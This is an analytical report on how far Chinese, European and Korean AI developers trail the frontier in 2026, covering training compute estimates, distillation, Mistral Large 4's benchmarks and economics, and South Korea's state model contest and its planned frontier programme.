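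DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3 had taken sixteen months earlier. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute would have risen more than eightfold over the same period. At normal efficiency, 10,000 H200s, the allotment that several Chinese internet companies received, could pretrain V4-Pro in under six weeks. The same chips would need about five years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

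Moonshot built a larger model, Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on about as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4, pretraining took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a small fraction of Grok 4's total. The two companies also use each other's methods. K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a Moonshot design in the rest, while DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for updating parameters that Moonshot helped make practical for large models.

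K3 was very close to the frontier. On release it was two points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, and it came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Moonshot did not sell K3 at a discount, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, whereas R1 had sharply undercut its rivals. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now leads the open-weight models but is 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the index. The index has changed versions since July, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but a widening that large is probably real.

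### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

DeepSeek puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier, based mostly on reasoning tests. Outside estimates range from about two to nine months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag as the age of the earliest closed model with the same Intelligence Index score. By that measure, V3 was 9.8 months behind at its release and V4-Pro only 2.2, the smallest lag recorded there as of mid-2026. Readers commenting on *How far behind are open models?* compared V4-Pro with closed models on a wider set of tests and put it about five months behind some and eight or nine behind others.

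The two comparisons also disagree about the trend. In the Intelligence Index count, the lag peaked with V3 in December 2024 and then shrank. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest when R1 appeared a month later and has grown since. The two dates can be partly reconciled, because R1 was one of the first copies of a reasoning model and briefly brought open-weight developers close on the tests that such models do well. The choice of tests matters more for the period after R1, and tests with secret questions deserve more trust.

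Epoch AI finds a steadier lag. Its average for 2026 is four months, or eight points on its own index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another of its estimates, apparently earlier, was three months and seven points. A roughly constant lag is impressive when the frontier moves this fast, and it needs explaining because Chinese developers have much less compute.

### Three ways to offset a tenfold gap

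Epoch AI examined that question in April 2026, before V4 and K3 came out. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with a tenth of the compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold when everyone benefits equally.

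Epoch AI concludes that richer labs probably invent faster. Testing ideas takes compute, and the leading labs have more of it and pay better. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. There is still a decent case that scarcity helps invention, because it pushes researchers towards risky ideas that save compute. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run prefers recipes that it knows will work. Latent attention and GRPO, for example, both came from DeepSeek.

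Copying works to some extent. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. Its average accuracy score was 80.3%, against 90.2% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, several developers had reasoning models within months. But DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, so Google and Anthropic can copy them too. Economists who study how ideas spread between firms have found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. That does not sound like enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

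Distillation looks more promising. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples that R1 generated, around 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI compiled the test results on the AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
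| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but about a third lower on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that a distilled model needs several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. This reduction varies too much between tests to generalise from. Alibaba had also already pretrained Qwen on trillions of tokens before distillation added the 4 billion.

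Broader sets of tests suggest several-fold savings. Olmo 3 needed a sixth of the usual tokens, partly because of distillation, and OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. The small models are worse at recalling facts, however.

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as R1's distillation used. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but not replace a developer's own reinforcement learning. Others suggested that Anthropic had trained on DeepSeek's outputs, which Epoch AI reports as hearsay.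 There is little independent evidence. Analysts who compare the characteristic phrases of different models have inferred that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but shared phrases may have other causes.

A hundred billion tokens of distillation data is only 0.3% of the size of V4-Pro's pretraining data. Distillation on that scale can teach a model to reason and write code, but it cannot replace pretraining. The leading labs can also restrict access to their strongest models, and distilled models may be tuned to a few benchmarks. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

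K3's near-tie with GPT-5.6 Sol three months later counts somewhat against that pessimism. Grok 4's training run used perhaps 25 times as much compute as K3's pretraining, yet K3 was well ahead of it by July 2026. But Grok 4 was a year old by then, and Epoch AI considers it inefficient for its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also further behind the top than K3 had been, which suggests that Moonshot could not hold its position.

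Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, a surprising admission from a company that had listed its shares in January. Epoch AI sees little chance of the gap narrowing in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while China struggles to increase its own chip production. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds a reason unrelated to export controls. Closed labs can train directly on feedback from their many users, and the money those users pay funds the next round of investment.

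The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month if one company could link them all in a single cluster. If Beijing let them in, it would be an unusually clean test of how much chips matter, because DeepSeek's and Moonshot's researchers and methods would be the same at first. If their lag then shrank within a year or so, chips were the bottleneck.

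## Mistral: Europe's leading developer

Mistral, a Paris start-up, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, while the US government bars DeepSeek and Moonshot from buying the chips they want. Yet Mistral's best model scores below the best Chinese ones. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Mistral published its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, later that year, and its models have generally trailed the top American ones (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

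### The models before Large 4

Mistral was fairly close to the leaders in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*, the November version of Mistral Large 2 ranked 11th of the 93 models Epoch tracked at the time. It has the same score on Epoch's capability index as a model OpenAI released two days later. This comparison slightly overstates Mistral's position, because OpenAI had already previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September.

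Mistral was slow to add reasoning to its largest models. Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Franzen's (2026) *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* reports that Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* groups it with models that don't reason. Large 3 scored 23 on the Intelligence Index, according to an Artificial Analysis post that OKX reproduces. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, had 42.

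Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, scores 27 points in the same post. Small 4 can reason, but it has only 6.5 billion active parameters, less than a sixth as many as Large 3. If such a small model could beat Large 3, then Large 3's main weakness was probably its post-training, which more pretraining compute would not have fixed.

### Equity, debt and data centres

Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion at a valuation of about €10 billion. That sum could have bought only about an eighth of the company, although Techzine, which reports both figures, calls ASML the majority shareholder. Samsung then led a €3 billion round in September 2026 that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the round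 the largest ever equity round by a European technology company. Luxembourg and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, also took part, so Mistral is a national champion of sorts, though most of its investors are private.

Mistral first borrowed money for infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when seven banks lent it €723 million ($830 million) for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The GB200 and the newer GB300 belong to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with Grace processors. The dates below come from Techzine and Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*.

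| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mistral decides to build its own cloud |
| July 2025 | First GB200 racks arrive |
| December 2025 | First GB300 chips arrive |
| February 2026 | GB200s serve Mistral's own products; work is under way on a Swedish site, expected to cost $1.2 billion |
| March 2026 | First outside customers |
| Second half of 2026 | Planned opening of Bruyères-le-Châtel, at 44 megawatts |
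| End of 2027 | Target of 200 megawatts in Europe |
| 2030 | Target of up to 1 gigawatt |

Mistral took seven months to go from its first racks to a working service, whereas xAI started training 19 days after its first rack arrived. The comparison is a bit unfair to Mistral, which was setting up a cloud for customers and may have trained models on the racks before the service was ready. Still, Mistral had not run its own large clusters before. Its capacity target for 2030 is also modest by American standards, since xAI's Memphis campus already has 1.29 gigawatts.

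### How much compute Large 4 took

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026 and released the weights on October 29. The model, nicknamed Le Chonk, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that its router sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared by all tokens. The model takes text and images as input, and its training data covered more than 160 languages.

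Mistral trained it on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen rounds the number to 4,000 and reports that training took roughly two months. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If the run reached 35% of that peak for 60 days, the hardware formula gives:

4,000 × (60 × 86,400) × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

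Assuming 30% or 40% of peak instead would change the result to 1.6 or 2.1 × 10^25. The number of GPUs is a larger uncertainty. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, writes that each of the 3,800 units holds two Blackwell GPUs, which would double the estimate. But the electricity supply suggests that there are only 3,800 GPUs in total. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Mistral trained on a 10-megawatt cluster, which would provide 1.3 kilowatts per GPU for 7,600 GPUs or 2.6 kilowatts for 3,800. Meta's Llama cluster needed about 1.7 kilowatts for each H100, and a Blackwell GPU uses considerably more power than an H100, so 2.6 kilowatts is plausible and 1.3 is probably too low.

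Based on the token formula, the true figure may be lower. With 49 billion active parameters, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 60 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. If Mistral used about as many, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP. In that case the cluster ran at less than 20% of its peak, or part of the two months went to other work, such as reinforcement learning.

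A total between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP seems most likely. That is about as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro and Moonshot for Kimi K3, and 2% to 4% of the compute used for Grok 4. It puts Large 4 at or above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the EU's extra duties on large models. The run was also cheap. Two months on 4,000 GPUs is 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million to $17 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, though Blackwell GPUs probably cost more.

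The FLOP count is a poor measure of how much hardware the reinforcement learning used. According to Deutscher, Mistral's software ran tens of thousands of attempts at tasks in parallel and generated 33 billion tokens a day, just under half of which went into training. By the token formula, a day of this generation and training took about 1% of the operations that 4,000 Blackwell GPUs could perform in that time. Mistral may have used only part of the cluster, but generating text also leaves much of a chip's calculating capacity idle while it waits for memory. A developer can therefore fill a large cluster with reinforcement learning while adding little to its estimated training compute.

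### How good Large 4 is

Mistral described the preview as competitive with the strongest open models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points, behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On October 27, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of a French article, reports that the model's score fell from 38 to 25. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the gaps reported in that summary.

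| Model | Before October 27 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published in November) | 55 | about 46 |
| Best model with published weights in late October | about 46 | about 32 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 38 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4, released version | – | 26 |

The score for the released version is from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. On version 5, Large 4 is about 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and 32 behind Opus 5.5. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points in the change to version 5, while Opus 5.5 lost none. This fits the earlier finding that open-weight models do worse on secret questions.

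Mistral continued the reinforcement learning for three weeks between the preview and the release. By Mistral's figures, this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. GLM-5.3, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, scored 40%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The extra training also roughly halved the cost of an average task on the Intelligence Index, from $4.21 to $2.06. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) had called running costs the preview's biggest flaw, and the reduction addresses much of that criticism. But the index score rose by only one point, so the gains were mostly limited to what Mistral had trained for.

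Some of Mistral's claims about Large 4 go too far. Stock told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows it at 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%. Large 4 does have the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Maier points out that this is partly because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse the task and score near zero.

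Other evidence is more favorable to Mistral. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge AI, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, though they preferred Opus 5.5's to Large 4's 78% of the time. The Intelligence Index, at least in version 4.0, consisted of English-language tests, so it didn't measure performance in the other languages in Mistral's training data.

On October 8, two days after the preview, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that he attributed the new model's abilities to much greater computing capacity. His forecast is hard to believe given the scores. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released by early July, 47 points on version 4.3 of the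 index, the version in use shortly before the preview. Large 4 was therefore nine points behind a three-month-old model, and to catch Opus 5.5 it would have needed 20 points plus whatever the leaders gained in the meantime. Mistral might catch up sooner on a few coding tests.

### Research lab or hosting company?

In August 2026 Mistral (2026) announced that it would host other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also began selling European Compute Units, which give companies access to Mistral's data centres in return for multi-year commitments. It already rented out GPUs and adapted models for individual customers. It also has an agreement with Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company.

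This can look like a developer turning into a hosting and consulting firm, and the models Mistral had released by then support that view. Medium 3.5, the best of them that Artificial Analysis has scored on the current index, has 5 points. Customers could almost certainly run a stronger model from Z.ai on Mistral's own servers. Paul Murphy, an early investor, came close to conceding the point in an interview for *Mistral's first investor says it is "uniquely positioned" as a Western counterpart* (Butcher, 2026). He argued that what businesses need mattered more than chasing OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks.

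Mistral presents hosting as part of the same plan, because its customers want both models they can control and reliable computers to run them on. Large 4 is good evidence for this view, because Mistral trained it in its own data centres and serves the preview from them. The model's licence also protects the hosting business. Anyone may download and use the weights, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service.

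The hosting business may still not explain why Mistral trails Moonshot. Large 4 probably took about as much compute as Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier and scored at least 42 on the version of the index where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Both companies had enough chips for a run of that size, so the difference more likely comes from data, post-training or the number of experiments beforehand. Mistral's largest model did not reason until October 2026, and the company has had less practice than Moonshot at reinforcement learning on that scale. Moonshot may also have benefited from distillation, if Anthropic's accusation is correct. Mistral advertises a "clear lineage" for its model, which appeals to banks and governments but may rule out distillation.

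Mistral's customers help its revenue but hinder its research. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance and manufacturing mostly ask for business continuity, because they worry about losing access to closed models. They had reason to worry after June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Mistral can win such customers without the best model. But most of them run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, so Mistral presumably sees little of how they use them, while OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from millions of users.

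Staffing and regulation seem to matter less. Lample's science team has grown from three people to about 300, though that total does not show how many good researchers have left. Lample and Mensch still lead the company, whereas most of xAI's co-founders have left. EU rules did not visibly delay Large 4. The weights came out 23 days after the preview, two days later than planned, and Mistral used the time for more training. The rules may still take up staff time without delaying a release.

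Compute explains much of the gap between Mistral and the leading labs. If Mistral used all 13,800 GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel for a single three-month training run, at 35% of peak performance, it would get about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and Mistral also needs those chips to serve its customers. Power is not yet a constraint at 10 megawatts, but it could become one as Mistral expands toward a gigawatt.

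Mistral's clusters are small because it lacks money. The €3 billion arrived a month before the Large 4 preview, too late to affect the model, and Mistral plans to divide the money between research, infrastructure and commercial growth. The whole sum would cover about a month of compute and infrastructure at the rate Anthropic was spending last summer.

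## South Korea: a state competition to build a national model

Mistral had to persuade investors and banks to pay for its chips, but in South Korea the government pays for many of the chips and much of the data, and makes companies compete for them. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted a general-purpose model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign developer, and that reached at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. No Korean team has come close to that target, and by the autumn of 2026 the ministry was planning a separate programme with about ten times the money.

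### How the contest works

The ministry set up a knockout contest instead of picking a national champion at the start. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the contest in detail. Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. An evaluation about every six months would cut the field to four, then three, then two, and the remaining teams would receive the resources of those eliminated. The two finalists would keep their state support through 2027.

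Some of these companies had real experience. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT came out. The state gave them the following help in the first round:

| Input | What the state supplied | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3,000 H100-equivalents, rented from SK Telecom and Naver | The other three teams |
| Shared data | About $45 million, spent mostly on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, plus some government records | All five teams |
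| Data of the team's own choice | About $2 million per team | All five teams |
| Researchers | About $1.4 million per team for recruiting abroad | Only Upstage took it up |

The recruiting money would have paid four junior research scientists for a year at OpenAI and Anthropic salaries. The other four teams may have thought that too little to bother with, or they may have been happy with the staff they had. The state's help with hiring researchers was tiny compared with its help with chips and data.

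The chip allotment has since grown by about two and a half times in a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. Each of the three teams got roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents in the first round, 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, and about 1,000 B200s in the second half. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

A ministry official put the cost of renting 1,000 B200s for six months at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, a transcript of the briefing. That is nearly $7 per chip-hour, more than twice the highest price that Denain and Wu assume, though for a newer chip. At 35% of peak, the chips would supply about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Mistral used for Large 4. If a Korean team put a quarter of its state-provided compute into a final training run, the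 top of the usual range, that run would use about as much as DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. The larger companies can add chips of their own.

The state's total budget for the contest is about $350 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 alone.

### Naver and the borrowed encoders

The ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside experts, and 25 for tests by users. In January 2026, LG scored highest in all three parts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Its total was 90.2, against an average of 79.7, and it got the full 25 points from a panel of 49 people who work with AI. NC AI came last and was eliminated.

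Four teams should have gone through, but the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud. Naver's model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family to take in images and sound. An encoder is a separate, smaller network that turns a picture or a recording into numbers that the language model can read. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source tools and designs, but required them to start from newly initialised weights and train those weights themselves. Naver was disqualified because it hadn't trained the Qwen encoders itself, although their licence had no restrictions and nobody objected to it.

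Naver argued that the encoders were separate from the main model and that it could replace them with its own at any time. Kan and colleagues also object, fairly, that the ministry decided how much a team could borrow only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule itself is easier to defend than its timing. Naver held the encoders' weights, so Alibaba could not have switched them off, and in that sense the model was already independent. But the contest was also meant to test whether Korean teams could build every part themselves, and using a borrowed encoder does not show that they can.

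Naver accepted the decision and did not apply to re-enter the competition, although the ministry would have let it. The ministry then held an extra round to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a small start-up. Critics pointed out that the ministry was changing the rules halfway through.

### The highest-scoring model goes out

All four teams published their newest models in July 2026, and on August 18 the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. This surprised many people because Motif 3 had by far the highest Intelligence Index score of the four. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the four Korean scores, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives 63 for Claude Opus, the leader at the time. A model needed 59.85 points to reach 95% of the leader's score.

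| Model | Index score | Share of the leader's score | Points short of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 63 | 100% | – |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | 47 | 75% | 12.9 |
| Solar Open2 (Upstage) | 37 | 59% | 22.9 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | 56% | 24.9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 31 | 49% | 28.9 |

Money Today, reporting on the ministry's briefing, gives a lower pass mark of just above 57. That doesn't match 95% of the leader's 63 or of Fable 5's 62. It does match 95% of 60, or 95% of GPT-5.6's 61 with the decimals dropped, so the ministry may have used an older leader's score or the lowest of the top three. Motif fell at least ten points short either way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the mark in July, so the target was not absurd.

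Motif lost because of how the ministry turned these scores into points. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and tests by a state agency for the other 15. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. That fits a simple conversion:

points = 25 × index score / 100

Motif would get 11.75 points and LG 7.75. The best model in the world scored 63, so nobody could have earned more than about 16 of the 25 points, and the index counted for much less than its official weight. If the ministry had divided by 63 instead of 100, Motif's lead over LG would have been 6.3 points rather than 4.

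Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports similar gaps between the best and worst teams in the expert review (2.4 points) and the user tests (5 points). Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both. The ministry did not publish each team's total, so outsiders can't work out whether the other conversion would have saved Motif. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung called the differences slight.

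Motif filed an objection on August 27, asking for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons and an answer on whether the user tests were blind. It did not ask to be reinstated. Kan and colleagues say the tests were not blind, so users may have favoured the famous names. They also complain that the experts graded vague qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", some of which favour a conglomerate over a start-up. They had heard that some experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad. That would be an odd reason to lower a team's score, because the contest requires every team to publish its technology.

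The ministry replied that the project was meant to produce models people would use, and that it had agreed the criteria with the companies and announced them in advance. It had also raised the weight of usability in the expert review from 10 points to 15. It said it withheld individual scores to avoid harming the companies. Ryu told reporters that the panel of 185 members of the public, whose scores made up 10 of the 25 user points, had not changed the result. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmark, so the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation. The ministry therefore did not count the suspicion against Motif.

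Rewarding usability makes sense if the aim is wide use in Korean industry. SK Telecom had already supplied a model for defence work, and Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and to Korean-made chips. But the criteria also served the project's headline target, which was about performance, and the ministry dropped the team closest to meeting it. LG, which had won every category in January, had the lowest index score in August and stayed in the competition.

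The ministry promised a decision on the objection within 15 days. The contest still had only three teams at the end of September, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had partly conceded the wider point on the day Motif objected, when he asked whether a system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changes every three to six months.

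The contest is unusually good evidence about bottlenecks because the state gave the teams similar numbers of chips and much the same Korean data. Motif, with under thirty people and 768 chips, beat two of the country's biggest companies by 12 and 16 points. Neither money nor chips can explain that ranking, which leaves the teams' skill and focus. The index is mostly in English, so it reflects little of the Korean ability that the ministry praised in SK Telecom's model, and it barely measures the safety and reliability that LG had worked on. Still, a 16-point gap seems too large to be explained by different priorities alone.

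### The frontier programme for 2027

At the August briefing, Ryu claimed that the gap between Korean models and the best in the world had narrowed since January. He also said the ministry was considering restructuring the project because the gap was still so large. By October the ministry had settled on a second programme alongside the contest. Ryu said in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* that it did so because no team could reach the frontier on 1,000 GPUs, and because the companies and experts he had consulted wanted the country's resources in one place.

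The ministry plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into this frontier programme. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, breaks the budget request down into 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of the class of Vera Rubin (Nvidia's successor to Blackwell), 800 billion for data and 25 billion for developing talent. The total is 4.675 trillion, which is why some officials and newspapers write 4.6 trillion and others 4.7.

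The chip budget is about $286,000 per GPU. xAI's Memphis campus cost about $73,000 per chip, buildings included, by Epoch AI's estimate. Newer chips cost more, but probably not four times as much, so the Korean budget presumably also covers years of power and operation. The data budget buys about a trillion tokens at roughly $600 per million, forty times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output. A trillion tokens is only 3% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, so the spending makes sense only for very high-quality data, such as expert work for post-training.

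Only about half a percent of the budget is for people, so the ministry evidently believes that chips are the bottleneck. But teams with equal chip allocations finished its contest 16 points apart, which suggests that chips are at most part of the bottleneck.

Participating companies have to match the state's investment with private money. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the whole programme at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The total is about $12 billion, which would cover less than four months of compute spending at Anthropic's recent rate.

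Ryu has lowered the goal accordingly. He called parity with the richest American companies unrealistic, but thought a model close to China's best open ones was possible. He is probably right as far as compute goes. Even if a Vera Rubin chip were no faster than a Blackwell one, 10,000 of them would supply about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in three months at 35% of peak. That is seven times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and more than three times the likely figure for Kimi K3. But the programme will not start until March 2027, and the Chinese developers will have advanced further by the time a Korean model is ready.

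The state will also fund the work differently. Bae told parliament in October that he had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists, but feared that people would see this as a gift to favoured companies, because the new programme would provide more than 10,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 for each team in the contest. The ministry therefore decided to hold an open call and to buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public gets some of any profit. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will vet the investment. The ministry may set up a separate company to build the model, but had not decided by late October.

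The contest's third evaluation will pick two finalists in mid-February 2027, about when the ministry plans to choose participants for the frontier programme, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The finalists will not get into that programme automatically, but they can apply, perhaps with some priority, or adapt their models to particular industries. The ministry will keep its original plan for each finalist to have 1,000 GPUs through 2027, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

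### What the critics object to

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites two academics who doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University worries about paying twice for the same data, and wants the ministry to state its target because the frontier will have moved by next year.

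Choi's point about the moving target seems more serious. The 95% goal was relative to models from the previous six months, so it rose with every American release, and the ministry could have foreseen this in 2025. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, made the same complaint more sharply, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

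The timetable is also awkward because the ministry plans to open applications for the frontier programme in December, two months before the contest ends. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage therefore have to prepare bids while still finishing the models for their last evaluation. One of the contest's expert judges told 이 that the companies were bound to be confused. In mid-October, 유 complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* (2026) that the ministry had not yet explained how it would choose companies or what they would gain by joining. These details matter because the ministry is asking the companies for more money than the state is putting in.

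Park warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become a monopoly for whoever controlled it, and that the government might pressure businesses to contribute. He also asked for records of how the ministry had reached the decision. Bae replied that some of the meetings had no minutes.

The National Assembly still passed the 2027 budget on December 2. It kept the ministry's full 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026, including the money for the frontier model. The programme's money comes from a new Future Response Fund, which the parties had argued over until the last day. The opposition won tighter limits on the fund, so the government may now change up to 20% of the fund's spending plan on its own authority instead of 30% (박 (2026), in *여야, 825조원 내년 예산안 합의…미래대응기금 자체 변경 한도 20%로*).

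Reactions the next day were mostly about who would benefit. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to become the first customer of Korean AI companies and to reserve some of the GPUs for universities and small firms (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). Kim Kee-eung of the technical university KAIST asked the ministry not to forget young researchers and students while it tries to catch up. Both requests are modest next to a 3.85-trillion-won chip order, and Kim's concerns researchers, the input on which the state has spent least.

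### Data centres for whom?

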